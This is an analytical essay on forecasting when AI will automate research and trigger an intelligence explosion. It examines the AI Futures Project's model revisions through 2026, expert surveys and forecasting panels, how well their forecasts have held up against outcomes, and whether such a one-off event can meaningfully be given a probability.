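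The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. Its forecast for what happens after full automation was also more cautious. If research taste kept improving but coding and computing did not, each doubling of AI's contribution to research came sooner than the last in 38% of the simulations, but with median inputs each took 20% longer than the last. Increases in computing could still speed up progress.

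The forecast still depended on the shape of the horizon trend. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching from an accelerating trend to a constant doubling time delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using a recent doubling time of about four months changed the date to 2030.

### April and August 2026: earlier again

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave four main reasons. METR had revised its measurements, the newest models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Claude Opus 4.6 had so impressed Kokotajlo that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need,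 from three years to one.

That last change was a new judgement about what the measurements mean. At one doubling every four months, reducing the requirement threefold brings the date forward by about six months, which could be up to a third of his total revision.

By August the team wanted to rely less on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreements about acceleration led to vastly different dates. This was close to titotal's complaint a year earlier. The team added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

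The uplift method can be calculated by hand. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

But the current uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04, the bottom of a range from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while employees at Anthropic had reported a fourfold speed-up. With his other two values unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

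All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project admitted that its members might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, although they mostly chose the values before looking at the results.

The August update also made the model simulate the training run that turns a software improvement into a better AI, which reduced the chance of a very fast explosion. It also specified that the team's forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The team's earlier documents had implied an allowance for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the team had not thought much about this, and some members had made no such allowance. The April and August dates may therefore not be exactly comparable.

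### How far reality kept up with the story

The team could also forecast by checking how quickly real figures were approaching the scenario's many numbers for 2025 and 2026, which include benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule but found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With data up to July 2026, that figure rose to about 75%.

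In the story, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The result depends on how the predictions are combined. Different ways of averaging by category gave a pace between 58% and 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The projected start of the takeoff differs by eleven months between the lowest and highest of these figures. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they preferred the category results, which were less flattering.

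In August the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's, but AI's speed-up of software research, the measure that matters most for an explosion, was far behind most of the others. This was partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up had been when the scenario began. The scenario was also wrong that China would have merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. Its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the seven months the team found.

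Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up research progress 1.7-fold. On this measure, reality was now five months ahead of the scenario instead of behind it. AI's contribution probably did not grow that much between August and November. More likely, the team's August estimate was too low, METR's is too high, or both.

### November 2026: back to 2027

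Even the most aggressive of the August model's three versions, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

After METR's figure differed from their model's prediction, Lifland and colleagues updated the model's dates by keeping only the simulations in which AI's speed-up matched that figure. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. This median became later when they also required a smaller speed-up, of 1.2-fold, in May 2026, because this ruled out runs with faster growth.

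Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence if the model has the right form. But when fewer than one run in 25 survives, the forecast depends on unusual combinations of inputs that nobody had examined closely. If the surprise came from a mistake in the equations, the surviving runs also contain that mistake. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration means the 1.7 figure is uncertain too.

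The team therefore also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's ratings of how much research its AI does gave late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. These methods do not account for AI further speeding up its own progress, so their dates may be too late. Most also rely on data from or about Anthropic, so they could agree even if Anthropic is unusual or its figures are flattering.

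The blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one appeared by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because the AI companies had already been describing the acceleration.

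### Did the ranges hold?

The table keeps the milestones apart. Dates in brackets are 80% ranges, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
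| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The November update gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. That range presumably shows the spread between the authors' estimates, not an error bar. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in August, had a median of January 2029 for the Automated Coder, with a range from January 2027 to January 2050.

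Lifland's first two revisions to his Automated Coder forecast stayed well inside his December range. The November revision was larger, because he now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Such a researcher can also do the coding, so this implies an Automated Coder by the end of that year. In August he had given only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027. His median therefore moved by at least two years in three months, to near the edge of his previous range. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was already in November 2027, so the same evidence hardly tested his range for that milestone.

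A calibrated forecaster can make a move like Lifland's, but only so often. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance, roughly what Lifland's August figures imply for an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. If they reason consistently, the probabilities they might hold after seeing later evidence must also average 20%. The probability can therefore rise to 50% in at most two cases out of five, even if it falls to zero in the others. A forecaster who often makes such moves has been giving ranges that are too narrow.

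The model's forecast of the speed-up looks worse, because METR has since estimated the speed-up and its estimate fell outside the 90% interval of even the most aggressive version. If AI's real contribution were near the bottom of METR's range, the miss would largely disappear. One miss among many checked predictions would also be normal. But the earlier model had needed a five-year correction in the opposite direction less than a year before, and two large surprises so close together suggest that the simulated ranges were too narrow.

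The direction of the revisions matters as well as their size. Forecasters who use all their evidence cannot know in advance whether the next piece will raise or lower the probability of an event by a given date. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected his next update to shorten his timelines, partly because of private information. If he already expected that, he should have shortened them somewhat at once.

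Repeated moves in one direction are a similar warning sign. From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland's median for human-level AI went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031. If each move were equally likely to be to an earlier or a later year, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that he was adjusting too slowly.

Moves towards later dates are harder to judge, because a median can drift later as time passes without the event. Between February 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. If the chance of arrival had been the same every year, those eleven months would have moved it by eleven months. The rest of the shift came mostly from him changing his mind, although a long tail of late dates in his forecast could account for some of it.

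The forecasters adjusted their model's results to allow for faults in it. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, largely because of unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. In August 2026 Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly for similar reasons. Based on their experience with the first model, they both made the forecast later. But an unknown mistake can also make a model's forecast too late, and METR's report surprised them in that direction. Kokotajlo's December adjustment widened his range in both directions, which is a better way to allow for mistakes whose direction is unknown.

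## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and their record

Simulated timelines depend heavily on the judgement of two or three people, while a survey can draw on thousands, although most of them have never built a forecasting model. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Over that period, the year by which researchers give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving has moved from 2061 to 2042.

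### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve and estimates the rest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes how this worked in the 2023 round. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

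The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This curve has a long tail of late dates, and two numbers determine its shape. The median answers to the three fixed-probability questions were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with its 50% point at 20 years can have its 10% point at 4.9 years and its 90% point at 52.8, so it closely fits a person who gave those three answers.

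Other people's answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

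How to combine the curves matters more. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. If five people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. In the survey data, the mean is higher than the median for early years and lower for late ones, so using the median gives a narrower range of dates. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better.

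Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. When respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 and the mean was 1,310.

The format of the question also changes the answers. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years collectively put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. Their headline date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

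### What the band around the curve measures

AI Impacts uses the bootstrap to put a 95% confidence band around its combined curve, resampling respondents much as METR resamples its tasks. A computer draws many samples of the original size from the respondents, allowing repeats, recalculates the average curve for each sample, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. The band shows how much the average might have changed if other, similar researchers had answered.

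Such a band can be narrow even when the respondents disagree completely. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. Suppose half had been certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and the other half certain that it would not. The average probability would be 50%, with a 95% interval of about 47.6% to 52.4%, even though every respondent gave a probability of 0% or 100%. Surveying four times as many people would halve the width of the interval, but nobody would know more about the future. Grace and colleagues point out that their 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 one because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more.

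Respondents disagreed widely. Adamczewski combined the question about all tasks with one about all occupations and looked at the probability each respondent's curve gave for 2048. A quarter of the respondents were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%. He shows only the middle half of the curves because a band containing 95% of them would cover nearly the whole chart.

The combined curve shows the uncertainty about the event itself. In 2023, it put the chance of HLMI at 20% by 2031 and 80% only by 2110. These dates describe what the researchers believe as a group, so they are useful as an error bar only if such beliefs have been reliable.

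The bootstrap also can't correct for people who never answered. For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found its respondents through conferences and journals in which those companies now publish less. This could make the survey's forecast dates too late. In interviews with 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more, or be more optimistic about their own work.

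### All tasks or all occupations

In every round of the survey, researchers have given much later dates for full automation of labour (machines that can do every *occupation*) than for HLMI (machines that can do every *task*). In 2023, the gap was 69 years.

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
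| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both definitions excluded the time businesses would take to adopt the machines, but some respondents may have considered it anyway. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people gave later dates because they had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science, but respondents would have to expect a lot of disruption for this to explain a gap of 56 years or more.

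Adamczewski treats the questions about HLMI and occupations as different wordings of the same question. When he gave them equal weight and used the median, the 50% date for the 2023 data was 2073, 26 years later than the headline date. Of the first 20 academic works he found citing the survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the questions. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

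The fall from 2047 to 2042 is also based on old answers, which AI Impacts collected 21 months before publishing the latest round in September 2026. At the time of the survey, no public model had reached a one-hour time horizon on METR's tests, so it doesn't measure how researchers reacted to the coding agents of 2026.

### Forecasting panels

A panel can put new questions to the same people every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, economists and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on short-term questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, based on answers collected in April and May 2026.

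Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, or more exactly that more than half of the panel will agree by then that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the experts' overall median around 2057 rather than 2050. This calculation is approximate because the medians it combines may come from different people.

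The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. This standard is lower than HLMI in one respect, because it leaves out physical work, yet the panel's date is later than the 2042 in the AI Impacts survey. This suggests that the panel's experts expect slower progress.

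Because the panel's definition requires AGI to be commercially available, these dates are a poor guide to when an intelligence explosion might start. An AI company could automate its research with a model it never sells, and that model would not count as AGI under the definition.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets anyone make predictions and gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that its two most popular AI questions concern general AI. The easier one requires an AI to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires an AI to give expert-level answers on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the AI to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.

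In late July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. These dates are much earlier than those from LEAP or AI Impacts, but the Metaculus tests are also easier to pass. An AI could pass even the harder one without being able to do every job. However, robots' difficulty with Lego could delay that date even if AI had already automated AI research.

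Sarma and colleagues regard the general shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, on forecasting sites and in models of computing power. But the people making these forecasts have watched the same systems improve and often read one another's predictions, so a shared mistake could affect all three methods.

### Asking about the explosion itself

Most of these questions ask when machines will reach some level of ability, but the date of an intelligence explosion also depends on what happens after that. AI Impacts has separately asked respondents to judge the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In each round up to 2023, roughly half thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

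This answer assumes that AI is already doing the research, so it has to be combined with a forecast of when that will happen. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and of being able to do the research and write such a paper itself within 19 years. The jobs they named as late to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics.

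The AI Futures Project expects the opposite order, with AI research among the first kinds of work to be automated. The researchers know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other work, which could make it seem unusually hard to automate. But they may also be right that the last parts of research will resist automation, and those parts alone could keep the feedback loop from closing.

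LEAP's experts predicted what share of the panel would later say that events had most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Their answer, 23%, was widely reported as the chance of that scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected this after criticism from titotal, the physicist who also criticised the *AI 2027* model. The 23% is not a probability of rapid progress, let alone of an explosion, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to describe it as rapid.

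Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers specifically about recursive self-improvement, defined as an AI helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. Of the respondents, 26% thought this ability already existed, 21% expected it within two years and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. The group is too small and loosely selected to represent the field. Respondents probably also interpreted the definition differently, since they disagreed about whether the ability already existed.

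Interviews can bring out such differences. The 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues agreed that recursive improvement was possible and expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking and doubts that anyone else knows it. He does give dates for AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

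### Erdil and Kokotajlo's odds

On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. In his notes to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%.

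Erdil described a feedback loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and that might produce ten years of progress in six months. He thought this was "maybe" 10–20% likely over the next three years. Because that period ends in late 2029, a strict reading of his words would put the probability of an explosion before 2029 somewhat below 20%.

He reached this figure by judging the evidence for such a loop too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, but said it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate a lot after that, with some uncertainty. He has a detailed model of AI timelines, but the number he gave on the podcast was his overall judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

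Such figures are best read as betting odds. If a ticket paid $100 if the explosion happened before 2029, Erdil should be willing to sell it for anything above $20, and Kokotajlo should be willing to pay at least $50. At $35 both would expect to profit. We could infer how confident they are from the trades they would accept, but not how the explosion would work. Both could trade without believing that anyone can calculate the probability precisely.

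They also agreed that the gap between them was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require serious planning. Erdil's 20% is compatible with a median of 2040 for full automation, because he can think an early explosion quite possible and still expect automation to take much longer without one. He had been more sceptical in an earlier appearance with Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation company Mechanize. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes both men as having timelines of 2045 or later and not finding an intelligence explosion plausible.

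### Old dates for the singularity

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast is hard to score because he did not attach a probability to "surprised". Suppose he meant a 5% chance on either side, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years will have passed without the event. About 73% of the remaining probability then falls in the four years to the end of 2030, and 27% falls after that or on never. The 73% is that high only because we assumed he gave a 5% chance to anything later than 2030.

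For about two decades, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, while many other forecasters have moved towards the first date. If human-level AI does arrive around 2029, he will deserve credit for an unpopular prediction, but that would not confirm the 2045 date. He allows 16 years between the two because his forecast extends the steady exponential growth of computing and doesn't rely on a sudden feedback loop. In Chan and colleagues' example, the explosion takes about a year and a half after full automation. Kurzweil also gives single years without ranges, so even two correct dates would be little evidence of how well calibrated he is.

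Famous predictions are a biased sample because people remember the striking ones. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. Many said it was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and failed predictions looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to live to see it. Older forecasters should then give nearer dates, close to the end of their own expected lives, but the data did not support this. One possible explanation for the concentration at 15 to 25 years is that this is near enough to be interesting but far enough away that nobody will soon prove the forecaster wrong. Alexander describes a similar idea,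 Platt's law, according to which transformative AI is always about 30 years away.

The AI Impacts surveys don't follow such a law. In 2016, researchers put HLMI 45 years away. The same distance would have given a date of 2069 in 2024, but they gave 2042. That is 18 years after the survey, the sort of distance that Armstrong and Sotala found in decades of failed predictions. Only the change in the researchers' forecasts since 2016 suggests that they were responding to evidence.

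Surveys of different people at about the same time can produce forecasts that are decades apart. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people, whose median answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of them were leading experts and that those who worked on AGI were the most willing to reply. Toby Walsh later surveyed two groups of AI and robotics researchers, whose median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2065 and 2061, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Part of the difference arises because Müller and Bostrom used a lower standard for HLMI.

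None of these surveys has clearly failed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance of it within nine years. Both deadlines passed without HLMI, but an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

### The record on narrower questions

AI Impacts also asks about narrower achievements, some of which have already happened. Its 2016 survey covered 32, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay. When Alexander checked the forecasts in 2023, he found that the experts had been too early about as often as too late, and that their median year for the essay was exactly right. The experts had also given the years by which they thought each achievement had a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Only one result fell outside these ranges. AI had not beaten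 the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by the 90% year.

Alexander calls these 90% ranges, but they leave out 10% at each end, so they are 80% ranges. The test was also easier than it looks, because after only seven years a range that extended to 2050 could have missed only by starting too late.

AI Impacts asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander checked, nine achievements had happened earlier than the median prediction, eight of them before the predicted range even began. Some had happened before the survey itself. For example, an AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Five others came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey, though the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

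Within months, eight of the 32 achievements had arrived before the dates by which the experts had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the experts had been well calibrated, about three would be expected to arrive that early. Most of the new achievements came from a single system, so the eight errors were not independent. The order in which the experts expected the achievements also correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which they happened.

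Alexander suggests that the 2016 group was partly lucky. If respondents tend to say "about six years" for anything that sounds moderately difficult, they will look accurate when it takes seven years and badly wrong when it takes three months. In the six years between the two surveys, the median prediction moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, which would be expected if respondents knew the right dates, and the six-year shift expected if they always named the same distance.

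More recent forecasts have also tended to be too slow. In late 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals within 22 years. OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts less than three years later. If even a few of them meet that standard, the forecast was nearly two decades too late.

LEAP's panel underestimated how quickly AI time horizons were growing, even though it could see the trend. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Naam gives about four hours for the same model.

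Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would have required a doubling about every 216 days. METR's slowest estimate, for the whole period since 2019, was 196 days, although it applied to 50% horizons. The experts had therefore assumed that progress would slow. They also gave AI an even chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days from Mythos Preview's level, it would reach eight hours by early 2027.

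Metaculus forecasters have done better than simple rules but have also found AI difficult. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, with a formula that uses only how often something has happened before. Alexander reports that Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. This may be because the AI questions were harder.

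### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows Brier scores for the podcast disagreement, with Kokotajlo's "over 50%" taken as 55%.

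| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 20% | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Kokotajlo, 55% | (0.55 − 1)² = 0.20 | (0.55 − 0)² = 0.30 |

People get the best expected score by saying what they believe. If Erdil thinks the chance is 20% and says so, his expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If he said 5% to sound more decisive, his expected score would be worse, at about 0.18.

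Judging a forecaster requires averaging scores over many questions, but the average can hide how well they did on the most important one. Suppose that Erdil and Kokotajlo had each answered 99 short-term questions with an average score of 0.15, and that the intelligence explosion then happened. Erdil's average would rise to 0.155 and Kokotajlo's to 0.151. They would still look almost equally good, although Kokotajlo had given the explosion a far higher probability.

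A good record on short-term questions suggests that a forecaster follows the evidence, understands the field and doesn't claim too much certainty. Panels that keep wrongly expecting benchmark progress to slow down are probably also predicting too late a date for the arrival of automated research.

Even a perfect short-term record would leave the feedback loop largely untested. Suppose one forecaster thinks the returns parameter *r* is 0.7 and another thinks it is 2. While people still do most of the research, both could make the same predictions about every benchmark for the next two years and earn the same scores. After full automation, the first would expect progress to slow down and the second would expect an explosion within a year. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right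 about both, his record will improve, but we will learn little about *r*.

Questions about the research process would be more useful, such as how much AI speeds up progress when a company's staff and chips stay the same. Kokotajlo's August model gave a chance of under 4% to the 1.7-fold speed-up estimated from METR's findings at Anthropic. If that estimate is right, the forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible.

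## Whether a one-off event can be given a probability

A Brier score compares forecasts with outcomes, and the intelligence explosion can have only one outcome. Some critics of forecasting therefore deny that Erdil's 20% or Kokotajlo's figure of over 50% measures how likely the event is. They accept that the two men are that confident, but see no way to check whether either is justified.

### No past cases and no tested theory

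In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify to a sceptic a probability that AI will cause human extinction. The forecaster could cite past cases, derive the number from a theory, or point to a good forecasting record. They think all three fail for extinction, and much of their reasoning also applies to an intelligence explosion.

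Past cases are a good guide to risk in car insurance. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. With AI, the choice can determine the whole answer, as Scott Alexander shows in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The probability of an intelligence explosion also depends on the reference class. Most of the self-reinforcing processes that Hanson considers soon slowed down, but the world economy did not.

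The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that anyone giving a one-off event a probability must first decide what kind of event it is. Each description suggests a different number, and calling the number a personal belief doesn't avoid the choice.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI extinction. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can at least use the growth law, but estimates of its crucial parameter, r, come from research done by people, and nobody has tested whether r stays the same when machines do the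 research.

The remaining reason to trust such a probability is the forecaster's record on other questions. The Cosmos Institute points out that superforecasters earned their calibration on questions with short deadlines and similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would start preparing for a landing because of that person's election record.

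Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record can hide large errors about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions about all kinds of events, it takes around a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it takes around a hundred million. But if both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, and roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that nobody could ever detect the error is therefore too strong in general, but it still holds for extinction, because nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble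 it.

Rare-event errors matter less for an intelligence explosion, because most forecasters don't consider it a one-in-a-million event. If two people's probabilities were as far apart as 20% and 55% on every question, about twenty questions would usually show whose were better. But it is hard to find twenty questions that resemble an intelligence explosion.

Researchers have tried to make up for the lack of outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's estimates. This worked well for forecasts of the effects of Covid policies. But if there is little evidence to find, forecasters can score well by staying close to the last published median, which would bring their estimates closer together without making them better informed.

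### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds (as in roulette), from uncertainty, where they understand the situation too poorly to calculate any odds, even in principle. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, reply that people can always say how strongly they believe something, so the distinction disappears. The Cosmos Institute answers that a number obtained this way looks like a risk estimate but lacks the feedback that makes risk estimates trustworthy.

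In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, checking it against the records would have revealed the mistake. But someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 5% can think of a different route to disaster and raise the number to 7.5%, and there is no record to check either figure against.

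The Cosmos Institute also asks what outcome could prove a 30% estimate wrong. This is a weaker point, because a single dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain either. Weather forecasters can be held to their probabilities because they make thousands of forecasts, so the problem is again that the singularity has no comparable cases.

Evidence does correct forecasts of an explosion to some extent. Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 in response to METR's report. But the report measured how fast people and AI improve AI together, so it couldn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down without the people. The date of automated research is therefore closer to Knight's risk, while what follows automation is closer to his uncertainty, and a single probability for "an explosion before 2029" mixes the two.

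### An event that depends on decisions

The event being forecast is also hard to define. Sarma and colleagues note that AI's abilities are uneven, so a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to general ability or far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

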